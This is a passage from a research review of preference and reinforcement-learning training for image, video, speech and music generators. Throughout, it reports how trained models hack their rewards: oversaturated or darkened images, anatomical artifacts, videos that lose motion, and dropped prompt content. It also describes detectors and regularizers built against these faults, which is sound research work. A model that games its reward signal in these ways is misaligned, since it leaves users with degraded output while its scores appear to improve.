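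Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) reach a much less favourable conclusion in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, a unified model that generates images as tokens, with each of four rewards: the human preference score HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether images match the prompt, and HPS combined with the detector. Training usually improved measures similar to the reward and worsened others. Training with HPS produced oversaturated colours, and training with the detector produced simple scenes with the object in the centre. Under all four rewards, they found structural artifacts such as duplicated limbs, distorted tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

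A further experiment tested whether reward models detect such faults. People selected 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had artifacts and one that did not. HPS gave the clean image the higher score in 53% of pairs, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a VLM to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The researchers used about 200 labelled images to improve the question's wording automatically, without retraining the VLM. With the improved question, ArtifactReward picked the clean image 80% of the time. The comparison with HPS favours ArtifactReward because its question was tuned for this task, while HPS was built to predict overall preference.

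Hong and colleagues' test includes all four quality measures that Liu and colleagues relied on. The table combines the two studies. Its first three columns of figures are for models before and after GenEval training, and ties count as half in the last column.

| Quality measure | Base model | Trained with KL penalty | Trained without KL penalty | Clean image preferred in Hong and colleagues' test |
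|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic Score | 5.39 | 5.25 | 4.93 | 42% |
| DeQA | 4.07 | 4.01 | 2.77 | 51% |
| ImageReward | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | 3.33 | 3.51 | 2.94 | 65% |

All four measures fell when Liu and colleagues removed the KL penalty, so they can detect a general loss of quality. They are much less useful for finding a duplicated arm in an otherwise attractive picture. The scores therefore support the claim that the penalty prevents a general decline, but the measures could have missed artifacts like those Hong and colleagues describe.

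Unlike Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Janus-Pro is not a flow model, and the smaller of its two versions produced unrealistic images before reinforcement learning. The smaller version's realism score on WISE, a test scored by GPT-4o, was 0.36 before training and between 0.41 and 0.48 after, depending on which of the four rewards was used. The larger version scored 0.55 before training, and training with HPS lowered this to 0.47. Scores on ArtifactReward did not rise meaningfully under any of the four rewards. These results are good evidence that existing rewards fail to remove artifacts, but weaker evidence that training with them always creates more.

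Regularization is harder to compare because only Liu and colleagues varied it. They trained with and without a KL penalty and adjusted its strength to keep the model close to the original. Hong and colleagues varied the reward instead, so they did not test whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the damage. A penalty that preserved how the base model draws anatomy would also preserve the model's errors.

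Zhang and Liu found an example of this trade-off in Flow-GRPO's public models. When prompted for a purple bear, the base model draws a toy, which the detector classifies as a teddy bear and marks wrong. The model trained with the KL penalty still draws a toy. The one trained without it draws an animal and succeeds every time, but all its images have the same pale background. It also does worse on some prompts, such as a white sandwich, for which its success rate fell from 28% to 3%.

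### How small score differences cause large changes

Reward hacking can occur even when the reward model ranks most images correctly. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a generator with UnifiedReward, and the score rose steadily while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the colours became oversaturated. They attribute this to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which turns tiny differences in reward into large advantages. If a reward model scores dark images slightly higher, and the images in a group are otherwise nearly equal, the update can reinforce the darker ones because they are dark.

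Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A separate model compares every pair of images in the group, and an image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If four images can be ranked consistently, their win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and their advantages are about 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. These values don't depend on how similar the images are, so the update is no smaller when the images are nearly equal. The benefit of win rates depends on whether a model judges two images more reliably side by side than separately. Wang and colleagues report less reward hacking and a gain of 5.84% on their own test of prompt following, which another VLM scores.

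Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, argue that reward models that predict human choices poorly are easier to exploit. In their tests, CLIP predicted 60% of choices and HPS 73%. Training on CLIP alone for 400 steps raised the CLIP score by 7.3% and lowered the HPS score by 2.8%. But HPS's accuracy on general preferences did not help it recognise artifacts in Hong and colleagues' pairs. A reward model's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave under optimization, because training pushes the generator toward cases where the reward model is wrong.

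### Loss of diversity

A generator can also raise its reward by producing almost the same image every time. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on PickScore without a KL penalty, it produced nearly identical pictures in a single style from different starting noise. Yet one of their four quality measures was higher than with the penalty, and the other three were only slightly lower. All four score one image at a time, so they don't measure variety across images, and the problem is visible only when several images for the same prompt are compared.

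The remedy they tested was a KL penalty, which kept the images visibly varied and reduced the reward only slightly, with a final PickScore of 23.31 compared with 23.41 without it. A model trained with the penalty can still lose some variety, however. Zhang and Liu measured diversity in the model trained on GenEval with a KL penalty, using the average distance between the visual features of eight images for the same prompt. Diversity fell from 0.36 to 0.24, and from 0.39 to 0.22 on position prompts, where the model tended to use one stereotyped layout.

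Some of this loss of variety is desirable, because failed images differ in many ways and a model that fails less often produces fewer of them. The rest comes from sharpening, in which training changes the model so that starting noises that used to produce other images now produce versions of the successful ones. This helps a user who wants a correct picture at the first attempt, but a user who generates eight pictures to choose from gets a narrower range.

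### The need for human judges

Researchers often test for reward hacking by scoring the trained model with reward models they did not use in training. This works only if the other models make different mistakes. Many of them were trained on similar human comparisons, and some use the same kind of network. Liu and colleagues suggest that PickScore overlaps with their quality measures, which would explain why removing the KL penalty seemed harmless in the PickScore experiment. If no measure detects malformed hands, agreement among the measures is not evidence that the hands are right.

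Average scores can also hide losses on individual images, so Ba and colleagues measure the share of images that beat the baseline on every reward. With their training method, 48% did so with two rewards and 17% with four.

A judge from another model family is a partial safeguard. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) uses a second VLM to answer the official judge's questions about each GenEval 2 image, and also asks it about visual styles that the prompt did not request. This can expose tricks that work on only one judge, but both VLMs may still accept the same errors. The gains from ArtifactReward have a similar weakness because GPT-4o assigned the scores. Adding ArtifactReward to HPS training raised the smaller Janus-Pro's realism score on WISE from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered its aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

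Human evaluation needs only about 400 independent comparisons to distinguish a true win rate of 55% from chance, and evaluators can use a checklist like the one Kamath and colleagues used to identify which requirement an image failed. Ba and colleagues used human evaluators, who preferred their method's images nearly 80% of the time. That is better evidence of improvement than a rise in any of the scores they trained on, although an overall preference does not show whether the images also became less varied.

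## Training experiments on video, speech and music

A video can fail in ways that no single frame shows. A face can gradually turn into someone else's, a cup can pass through a table, or nothing may move. In *Video Generation Models*, a survey of post-training methods, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) note that small errors accumulate over time and that stability can conflict with expressive motion. Reliable labels for what happens over time are also scarce and expensive, so researchers often rely on automatic scores.

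### Why frame-by-frame rewards favour still clips

The simplest reward for a video is the average of the scores an image reward model gives its frames. This average does not depend on the order of the frames, so repeating a single excellent frame gives the highest score. For example, if motion blurs the legs of a running dog, five frames might score 8, 7, 6, 7 and 7, for an average of 7. A clip that repeated the first frame five times would score 8.

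*OnlineVPO* (2024) tested image reward models on about 100 prompts with eight candidate videos each. The models did poorly at finding the video that trained annotators had chosen as best.

In *GraftOOD*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of training a generator on the average HPSv3 score of the top-scoring 30% of frames. They trained Wan2.1-1.3B, a small open video model, on 19,700 prompts. Dynamic Degree measures how far points in the picture move between frames.

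| Model | HPSv3 (training reward) | Dynamic Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4.70 | 48.61 |
| Flash-GRPO, which trains on one denoising step at a time | 5.11 | 28.67 |
| DiffusionNFT | 7.23 | 14.24 |
| FlowAWR, a related regression method | 8.10 | 4.86 |

The methods that raised the reward most also removed the most motion. VisionReward, a video scorer that Fu and colleagues did not use in training, rose from 1.26 to 5.11 under FlowAWR, so this second scorer would not have revealed the loss of motion. Video models trained with image rewards also pick up those rewards' biases in colour and light. *TAGRPO* (2026) reports that training with HPSv3 alone made videos too bright and too high in contrast.

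### Separate scores for picture, motion and prompt

*Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from the VideoAlign project, describes a dataset of 182,000 annotated pairs of clips from 12 generators. Most of the clips are four to six seconds long. Professional annotators compared the clips in each pair separately on visual quality, motion quality and match to the prompt.

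The resulting reward model, VideoReward, is a VLM with 2 billion parameters that takes video sampled at two frames per second as input. The video comes before the prompt, and each position in the sequence can draw only on earlier positions. Liu and colleagues therefore compute the visual and motion scores from two tokens placed between the video and the prompt, and the text score from a token after the prompt, so that rewording the prompt cannot change a clip's visual score.

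The annotators could also declare a tie. With r_A and r_B for the two clips' scores, the model assumes

P(A wins) = e^(r_A) / ( e^(r_A) + θ · e^(r_B) ), with θ = 5

and the same formula with A and B exchanged for a win by B. The remaining probability goes to a tie. Two clips with equal scores tie 67% of the time, while a clip with a two-point lead wins 60% of the time and ties 38%. This stops the model from inventing large differences between clips that people consider equal.

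On 26,500 pairs of videos from recent generators, VideoReward predicted the overall preference correctly in 73.6% of cases, excluding ties, compared with 67.6% for VisionReward. For motion quality alone, VideoReward scored 74.7% and VisionReward 61.0%.

The separate scores must then be combined into one training signal. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) adds them with fixed weights and normalises the total within each group. If visual scores in a group typically differ by 1 point and motion scores by 0.1, equal weights make the total depend almost entirely on the visual scores. *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by normalising each score within the group before adding them.

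Newer systems use more rewards. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) trains a video model intended for robotics with six: visual quality, match to the prompt, amount of motion, coherence of motion, consistency of human movement and physical plausibility.

### DPO with automatic labels

For *VideoDPO*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built preference pairs without annotators. They generated four videos for each of 10,000 prompts and scored them with OmniScore, which combines frame quality, consistency between frames and match to the text. They then trained on the best and worst video for each prompt, giving more weight to pairs with unusual scores.

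The gains were small. The open model VideoCrafter2 rose from 80.44 to 81.93 on VBench, a standard set of automatic video tests, and CogVideo rose from 79.30 to 79.80. VideoCrafter2's PickScore did not change. OmniScore follows VBench's design, so VBench partly repeats the criteria used to select the training data.

In the VideoAlign project, Liu and colleagues adapted Diffusion-DPO to flow models by replacing errors in predicted noise with errors in predicted velocity. The derivation multiplies each squared velocity error by (1 − t)², which is 0.25 at t = 0.5 but only 0.01 at t = 0.9. They compared this weighting with a constant one on an internal research model. VideoReward labelled the training pairs and also judged how often each trained model beat the original:

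| Weighting | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the derivation, (1 − t)² | 88% | 91% | 28% |
| Constant | 91% | 81% | 68% |

The mathematically derived version raised motion scores but made the videos follow the prompt less closely, which Liu and colleagues call reward hacking. A human study supported the constant version's gains over the original model. Excessive training still noticeably damaged the videos even as individual scores improved, so Liu and colleagues trained only a small LoRA correction.

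### An experiment with human labels for each second

Human comparisons can also favour clips with little movement. Current generators are better at slow scenes than at fast ones, so a pair often contains a clean, slow clip and a faster one with distortions, such as a misshapen arm. Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) argue in *DenseDPO* that annotators tend to choose the clean clip, and that DPO then trains the model to generate less movement.

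They tested this with a text-to-video flow model from Snap. For the plain DPO baseline, they generated two five-second videos from independent noise for each of 30,000 prompts and asked people which was better. Removing ties left about 10,000 pairs.

Their alternative starts from a real video x. They mix it with two different noise samples,

x_η = (1 − η) · x + η · ε, with η between 0.65 and 0.8

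and let the generator denoise both mixtures. The early denoising steps, which fix the overall movement, are skipped, so both results keep the real video's motion and differ mainly in detail. An annotator can no longer choose the slower clip.

The annotators also judged each second separately, and in more than 60% of the labelled pairs the preferred clip changed partway through. If clip A has a distorted hand in the first second and clip B flickers in the fourth, a single label for the pair would train the model to imitate one of these faults. DenseDPO instead computes the change in denoising error for each second and applies that second's label to it.

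The training labels came directly from people, so the experiment needed no reward model for training. The table shows results on 419 prompts involving human action. VisionReward was used to compute the last two scores.

| Training | Dynamic Degree | Visual quality | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 83.69 | 0.112 | 0.261 |
| Plain DPO | 72.55 | 0.172 | 0.355 |
| Pairs with shared motion, one label per clip | 79.95 | 0.152 | 0.347 |
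| Pairs with shared motion, one label per second | 84.73 | 0.179 | 0.359 |

DenseDPO used 10,000 labelled pairs, a third as many as plain DPO. In a human study on 128 other prompts, participants clearly preferred its amount of motion to plain DPO's and rated the two about equal on visual quality, consistency and match to the prompt. Wu and colleagues then merged each clip's per-second labels into one majority label to rule out better annotation as the cause. The advantage disappeared, so it came from the finer detail of the labels.

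Model judges are also more accurate when they compare short segments. OpenAI's o3 predicted people's choices between whole five-second clips only 53% of the time, little better than guessing. When it compared the clips second by second and took a majority vote, its accuracy rose to 71%. None of these tests used clips longer than five seconds, so they cannot detect the slow drift that Li and colleagues describe in long videos.

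### GRPO on video

DanceGRPO applies GRPO to flow models in nearly the same way as Flow-GRPO, by adding noise to the sampler. For video, Xue and colleagues trained the open model HunyuanVideo on 480-by-480-pixel clips using VideoAlign's visual and motion scores. They left out the text score because it was unstable. The run used 64 H800 GPUs, compared with 32 for their flow-based image models.

Every video in a group had to start from the same initial noise, because different starting noises led to reward hacking and unstable training. A plausible reason is that different noises produce different scenes, and the reward then favours certain scenes instead of better versions of the same one.

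On 1,000 test prompts, the visual score rose from 4.51 to 7.03 and the motion score from 1.37 to 3.85, a gain of about 2.5 points each. Xue and colleagues report these gains as 56% and 181%, but the percentages mean little because the zero point of such a score is arbitrary.

In a comparison on 200 prompts, human artists also preferred the trained model's videos. With one independent judgment per prompt, the win rate's margin of error would be about seven percentage points, small enough to confirm a clear preference but too large to compare similar training methods.

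A model's motion quality score can rise even as its videos move less. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, training with FlowAWR on HPSv3 raised VideoAlign's motion quality score from −0.34 to 0.47 while the motion almost vanished. Training directly on the motion quality score also reduced Dynamic Degree. The score probably rewards the absence of jerks and distortions, and a nearly still clip has few of either.

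Whether GRPO reduces motion in generated video can depend on the reward. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) trained the larger Wan2.1-14B with GRPO and several rewards. Training with VideoReward lowered Dynamic Degree, a measure of motion, while training with the paper's own reward model, which adapts its criteria to the prompt, raised it from 58.6 to 70.8.

*Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing* (2026) reports that reward training also cut motion in video editing, by 61% on clips with genuine movement, although the score for matching the text improved. A simple classifier trained on the reward model's internal features recognised 96% of completely frozen clips but only 53% of clips with milder suppression of motion. A generator's videos can therefore lose much of their motion without a clear signal from the reward.

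To remedy this, Fu and colleagues mix in videos from stronger generators, such as Kling and Seedance. In one sixth of the prompt groups, four of the eight videos come from these generators, and the model learns to imitate them. Dynamic Degree recovered from 4.86 to 44.41, while HPSv3 fell from 8.10 to 7.32. A similar mixture with Flash-GRPO reached a Dynamic Degree of 58.26, above the base model, but one of its example videos showed a deformed basketball player. Because deformation also moves pixels, a high Dynamic Degree does not prove that the motion is good.

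### Physical plausibility

A generated video can show smooth motion that breaks the laws of physics, so some rewards check a law directly. For example, a ball in free fall covers about 4.9, 19.6 and 44.1 centimetres after one, two and three tenths of a second. In each tenth of a second it falls 9.8 centimetres farther than in the one before, and a program can check whether a generated ball's positions follow this pattern. The NewtonRewards method uses a constraint of this kind, but applies it to estimated motion between frames instead of exact positions. It adds a second reward for keeping the object's appearance intact, because a ball that fades away would otherwise satisfy the constraint.

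This works for simple motions but not for those of a dancer or a spilled drink. For human bodies, *PhyMotion* (2026) uses a reward that scores the physical feasibility of movement in three dimensions. Human evaluators ranked the model trained with this reward highest on body structure, balance, naturalness of motion and overall preference, ahead of the larger Wan2.2 14B. Each part of the reward improved the physical property it measured. Scores on outside automatic tests rose by 7.1% on average.

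This is better evidence than a rise in visual quality, because people judged balance and body structure separately from overall appeal. However, it covers only human movement, and people can judge whether a fall looks right but not whether its acceleration is correct. *Scaling Mixture-of-Experts Video Pretraining for Embodied Intelligence* uses broader criteria for robotics, checking whether the relevant objects stay present, keep a sensible place in the scene and change as the task requires. These properties matter more than visual appeal when a robot plans from generated video.

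There is little reason to expect general preference training to improve the physics in generated video. A model can make fewer physical errors simply by showing fewer events, since a still clip contains no impossible collisions. A convincing test has to hold the amount of motion constant, as Wu and colleagues did for visual faults.

### Speech

Speech has a more definite target than video, because the generator must produce particular words in a particular voice. Three automatic rewards cover most of this:

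- For intelligibility, a speech recogniser transcribes the audio, and the program counts wrong, missing and added words. Two errors in a ten-word sentence give a word error rate of 20%.
- For speaker similarity, a network that recognises voices turns the generated speech and a reference recording into vectors and measures the angle between them.
- For naturalness, a network trained on listeners' ratings, usually from 1 to 5, predicts how people would rate the clip.

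Intelligibility is easy to check by comparing a speech recogniser's transcript with the text to be spoken, but the transcript leaves out much of what listeners hear. A monotonous reading gets full marks if every word is clear, just as a still clip does from a reward that scores each video frame separately. The voice vector can also reflect the microphone and the room, so a generator may raise its similarity score by copying background noise. Naturalness is the least certain of the three measures because the right intonation depends on meaning, and a sentence such as "You paid for this" can be a statement, a question or an accusation.

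The training methods carry over easily to speech and other audio. Many speech generators produce audio tokens, whose probabilities can be computed in the same way as those of text tokens. Liu and colleagues also report that researchers have extended GRPO for flow models to speech and audio. Listening tests remain necessary because speech can become duller even when its word error rate and voice match improve. A small panel rating a few sentences can detect a large fault of this kind, but its ratings provide little evidence about other voices, accents or long recordings.

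### Music

Generated music can't be checked against a transcript as speech can, and a request such as "upbeat workout music" fits many styles. MusicRL, in which Google researchers fine-tuned the music generator MusicLM in 2024, may be the largest preference experiment on music to date. They trained one version with automatic rewards for audio quality and match to the text. For a second version, they trained a reward model on 300,000 pairwise choices collected from MusicLM's users.

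In listening tests, people preferred both versions to the original, and a third version that combined the two kinds of reward did best. Audio quality and match to the text explained only part of people's preferences, so users' choices contain information that the two automatic rewards miss.

A more recent method, MR-FlowDPO, applies DPO to flow-matching music generators and selects its pairs with several automatic rewards, including one for match to the text. Listeners' overall preference rose, but match to the text did not consistently improve. Han, Mubarak and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models*, compare studies on several media and also conclude that raising preference does not always improve relevance to the text. A better-sounding track can win a comparison even if it has a piano where the user asked for a violin, so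 listeners need to judge sound quality and match to the text separately.

### Voices, likenesses and protected music

Rewarding a speech generator for speaker similarity makes it better at imitating any voice, including the voices of people who have not consented. According to the 2024 system card for GPT-4o, a model with spoken output, OpenAI addressed this partly by using preset voices from hired actors as the ideal answers in post-training. A separate classifier stops the output if the voice departs from the chosen preset, and OpenAI reports that it caught every meaningful departure in internal tests. Filters also block music in the output.

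OpenAI described several controls around its video generator Sora 2, launched in September 2025. People had to give consent before others could use their likeness, and OpenAI blocked uploads of photorealistic images of people at launch. It also checked transcripts of generated speech and blocked requests for music that imitates living artists or existing works. Such controls can prevent harm without changing what the generator has learned. The test of GPT-4o's voice safeguard measures the classifier, so it does not show how often the trained model would imitate a voice without that classifier.

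## Developers' reports, public votes and prompt rewriting

Developers of leading image generators combine many training ingredients, and they often publish a test of the combination but not of each part.

### Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL (June 2026), Xu and colleagues at Alibaba trained one copy of their image model to generate images from text and another to edit them. The generation copy had three rewards, each from a fine-tuned VLM:

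- The prompt-match reward ranks objects and their number first, then attributes such as colour, then positions, then actions. An image that fails on the first of these gets a low score however good the rest is.
- The aesthetic reward covers composition, lighting and texture.
- The portrait reward covers attractive faces, realistic skin and hair, and faults such as a wrong number of fingers. It makes the annotators' taste in faces part of the training target.

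The copy trained for editing had one reward for following the instruction and another for keeping a person's face the same. A separate network compared the faces because a VLM missed subtle changes in identity.

Like the DanceGRPO team, Xu and colleagues normalise each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. They vary the weights by prompt type, giving more weight to the portrait reward for portrait prompts and to prompt match for prompts that ask for lettering. Other developers also use separate rewards. *JoyAI-Image* (2026), for instance, describes Flow-GRPO training with one reward for aesthetics and one for prompt match.

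The team tried three ways of combining this training with classifier-free guidance. When they used guidance in both sampling and the training objective, the images eventually collapsed. Without any guidance, the rewards rose steadily, but the model lost artistic styles and could no longer draw well-known faces. The team therefore used guidance only to sample the images for scoring, which avoided both problems. AWM and DiffusionNFT train without any guidance, and tests of object counts or legible text would not reveal a loss of styles.

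Training on all 40 denoising steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations. Xu and colleagues trained on a subset instead, mostly the noisy early steps that determine the layout.

The last stage merges the two specialists into one model, because a copy trained for one task can get worse at the other. A student model, which starts from the original weights, generates an image, and at every step its velocity has to match that of the specialist for the task. The loss is the sum over steps of

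‖ v_student(x_t, t, c) − v_specialist(x_t, t, c) ‖²

The noisy images x_t come from the student's own path, so the student learns to correct the errors it makes. Only the specialists use guidance here, so the student learns to reproduce its effect and needs one network evaluation per step instead of two.

The overall score on Qwen-Image-Bench, which a trained model judge scores from 0 to 100, rose from 55.23 to 57.84. Creative generation gained 6.72 points and aesthetics only 1.57, although aesthetics had its own reward. Xu and colleagues offer example images as evidence for their choice of guidance and for using distillation instead of training one model on both tasks.

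### What an Elo gain means

Arena is a public website where visitors type a prompt, see images from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model an Elo rating. A model that leads another by d points should win a share

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale, where one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

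Arena Intelligence, which runs the site, has also trained models. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied one recipe to two open generators, FLUX.2-dev and Ideogram 4. The table converts both teams' gains into win rates against the starting model.

| Model | Elo before | Elo after | Gain | Expected win rate |
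|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.0, generation | 1115 | 1193 | 78 | 61% |
| Qwen-Image-2.0, editing | 1256 | 1349 | 93 | 63% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 1133 | 1202 | 69 | 60% |
| Ideogram 4 | 1204 | 1224 | 20 | 53% |

Even with the largest gain, voters would still choose the older model's image more than a third of the time. Ban and colleagues give error margins of 13 to 14 points for both FLUX.2-dev scores, and of 4 points before training and 13 after for Ideogram 4. If these are 95% intervals with independent errors, the true win rate is between about 57% and 62% for FLUX.2-dev and between 51% and 55% for Ideogram 4.

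Before-and-after ratings like these are good evidence that Arena's visitors prefer the later model, but they do not show which part of the training was responsible or test what a voter is unlikely to check. Wu and colleagues warn in their survey that evaluations often overrate progress because they give more weight to appearance than to correct structure and causality. A quick vote between two attractive pictures can have the same bias.

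Arena Intelligence runs the leaderboard, trains on its votes and is then scored by it. Voters do not know which company made an image, so they cannot favour it. But the prompts and votes used for training come from the same site as the final votes, so some of the gain may be specific to its users. In Ban and colleagues' automatic tests, which partly check for this, a model judge preferred the trained FLUX.2-dev to the original in 66% of comparisons with Arena prompts and 60% with 791 prompts from Multimodal RewardBench 2.

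### The Arena recipe

The recipe starts with a reward model that Ban and colleagues trained on about 5 million votes, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. Training on this reward alone made FLUX.2-dev leave out more and more of the prompt's content, though its images stayed attractive. The recipe therefore adds two checklists, which a VLM answers for every image.

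One checklist works like TIFA and DSG, with about 18 questions per prompt on whether the requested content is present. The questions form a tree, so if the image has no mandala, the question of whether the mandala is symmetrical also counts as failed. The other checklist checks for things the user did not want. It applies only to prompts that a classifier labels as strict, such as a spaceship with no background. A prompt such as "cat in red moccasins" leaves room for invention, so additions are not penalized. The classifier agreed with human labels on 89.5% of 400 prompts.

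After a first round of training, Ban and colleagues examined 205 prompts on which the new model had failed and found two recurring exploits: unrequested garbled text, and a drift towards photographs when the user had asked for another style. They built a detector for each. The detector for photographic drift compares the new image with one from the original model, because the right amount of realism is hard to judge from a single image.

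The detectors cancel reward instead of adding it. If z is an image's normalised preference reward and v is 1 when a relevant detector finds an exploit and 0 otherwise, the preference reward becomes

z − v · max(z, 0)

An image with z = 1.5 and garbled lettering gets 0, while one with z = −0.5 keeps that score. Avoiding an exploit adds no reward, so the model has no incentive to optimize for the detectors themselves. The final reward is the plain sum of the preference reward and the checklist scores, and the training algorithm is DiffusionNFT.

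Unlike the Qwen team, Ban and colleagues measured what each part contributes. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained model won against the original FLUX.2-dev, according to two model judges. The margins of error are about 2.5 percentage points.

| Training signal | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Preference reward only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Content checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
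| Both | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Both, with the checklist for unwanted additions | 64.2% | 56.1% |
| The same, with exploit detectors | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Average of the last two models' weights | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Combining preference with the content checklist brought the clearest gain. Using the detectors to cancel reward did not raise the overall win rate, but adding their verdicts to the reward as an ordinary bonus did much worse, at 52.6% with Gemini. The evidence therefore favours cancelling reward over adding a bonus, but not over using no detectors. The model with detectors did win more often because of clean lettering, and averaging it with the other model brought a small further gain.

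The value of using all 5 million votes is also uncertain. With Gemini as judge, the first-round win rate rose from 53.7% with a reward model trained on 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000 and 64.2% with the full set. But when Ban and colleagues replaced their reward model with the public PickScore, the final model scored 62.6% with Gemini and 62.3% with GPT-5.4, and which reward model did better depended on the judge. Each result comes from a single run. Each is also the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same prompts used to measure the win rates, so all the win rates are somewhat optimistic.

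### Absolute scores or pairs

The two teams ask annotators for different kinds of judgments. Arena's reward model learns from pairwise comparisons. For Qwen-Image-2.0-RL, Xu and colleagues tried both pairwise comparisons and absolute ratings from 1 to 5, and chose ratings. Their reward model assigns a probability to each rating, and the reward is the probability-weighted average. For example, an image with probabilities of 20% for a 3, 50% for a 4 and 30% for a 5 gets a reward of 4.1.

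Xu and colleagues argue that a rating records how good an image is, while a pairwise comparison records only which image is better. A narrow win and an overwhelming one produce the same label. However, GRPO and DiffusionNFT subtract the average reward for each prompt, so only the differences between images for the same prompt affect training. Ratings can still help by showing how large those differences are. But one annotator may give a 4 to an image that another would give a 3, a problem that pairwise comparisons avoid.

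The evidence for ratings is a set of example images in which the model trained with ratings has finer texture and fewer artifacts. The labels also differed in more than format, since the raters scored quality and fidelity on prompts drawn from portrait photographs, while the annotators who compared pairs had to put agreement with the prompt first. Ban and colleagues show that a reward trained on pairs can improve a strong model, but they did not try ratings. To find out which kind of label works better, a team would have to collect both from the same annotators on the same images, train a generator on each, and have people compare the results blind.

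### Why generators need prompt rewriting

Many current generators learn from long captions written by a VLM, because the text that accompanies images on the web is often short or wrong. For *Lens* (2026), a Microsoft team captioned 800 million images with GPT-4.1, at an average of 109 words each. In a test with small models, training only on detailed captions gave better GenEval scores than training on brief ones or on a mixture. But users often type prompts of only a few words, which are very different from these captions. Prompt rewriting reduces this mismatch by using a language model to expand the prompt before it goes to the generator.

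OpenAI popularized this arrangement in 2023 with DALL-E 3, which it trained mostly on detailed synthetic captions and paired with GPT-4 as the rewriter. Developers now publish instructions for the rewriter along with the model. Under the FLUX.2 instructions, which Ban and colleagues reproduce, the rewriter must add concrete detail about materials, lighting and surroundings. It must also specify the exact words on any signs or screens, since the generator otherwise fills these with gibberish. Under Ideogram 4's instructions, which are about 4,500 words long, the rewriter turns the request into a structured list of the background and each element.

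Prompt rewriting can change test scores as much as training does. Lens scored 0.843 on GenEval without a rewriter, 0.930 with GPT-5.5 as the rewriter, and only 0.820 with a very small language model in that role. The main comparison in *Lens* sets the 0.930 against 0.868 for the much larger Qwen-Image. When Qwen-Image also used GPT-5.5 as its rewriter, it scored 0.926, so almost all of the apparent lead came from the rewriter. A vote between two products can also mix the effects of the generator and the rewriter, and only a test that holds one of them fixed can separate the two.

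### Training the rewriter

A developer can improve a rewriter without training it. The Microsoft team gave GPT-5.5 summaries of failed images and had it revise the instructions, over several rounds. Other researchers train the rewriter on image rewards. It turns the user's prompt x into a longer prompt x′, a frozen generator G makes the image, and training maximises the average of

r( x, G(x′) )

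The reward should compare the image with the original prompt x. Otherwise the rewriter could raise its score by dropping whatever is hard to draw. The rewritten prompt consists of discrete words, so no gradient can pass from the image back to the rewriter. *GDB-Reward* (2026), on graphic design, therefore uses a policy gradient. The rewriter in *PRISM* (2026) learns from scores for meaning, aesthetics and preference.

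Rewriting prompts can reverse part of the gain from a generator's own preference training. In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a VLM rephrase test prompts. The GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3 rose from 0.58 to 0.63, but the scores of two models trained with reinforcement learning fell, from 0.92 to 0.81 for a Flow-GRPO model and from 0.88 to 0.77 for a DiffusionNFT model. Some rewrites may have changed the request, but the same rewriter helped the model without this training, so part of the improvement from reinforcement learning seems to depend on the wording of the training prompts.

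To prevent this, Wang and colleagues train the rewriter and the generator together. In each group, some images come from the original prompt and the rest from different rewrites, and all are compared using the same reward. The generator learns from every image, and the rewriter only from those made from its rewrites. The resulting system scored 0.97 on GenEval.

### What rewriting costs the user

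A prompt rewriter fills in details that the user left open and sometimes overrides ones the user specified. It can determine the apparent gender or ethnicity of people the user did not describe. The FLUX.2 instructions call for surroundings, which someone who asks for a logo on a plain background does not want. If the service hides the rewritten prompt, the user cannot tell whether the rewriter or the generator added an unwanted object.

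Longer prompts also reduce variety. *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) compares images made from the first sentence of a long prompt, the first three sentences and the whole text. In every model tested, the longer versions gave less diverse images. Detailed prompts are partly meant to narrow the range of images, but when a system expands a short prompt, the user did not ask for the added detail.

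The loss depends on how the service uses the rewriter. All of a user's images share the same added details if the service reuses one rewrite, but the details vary if it writes a new one for each image. In a few examples from Wang and colleagues, rewriting lowered the similarity between FLUX.1-dev's images for the same request from about 0.92 to 0.85, where 1 means identical. Images that vary too much no longer match the request, so *POET* (2025) proposes a filter that weighs the images' diversity against the expanded prompt's similarity to the original. A single setting controls the balance, and a service could let the user choose it.

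## Diagnostic experiments on visual hallucination

When a vision-language model describes a picture, it can mention things the picture does not show. Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog on a couch, with a cup, a book and a television on the far side of the room, and a model describes it as "a black dog on a couch beside a cup and a remote control". The remote control is an object hallucination, because the photograph contains none. "Black" is an attribute hallucination, and "beside a cup" is a relation hallucination.

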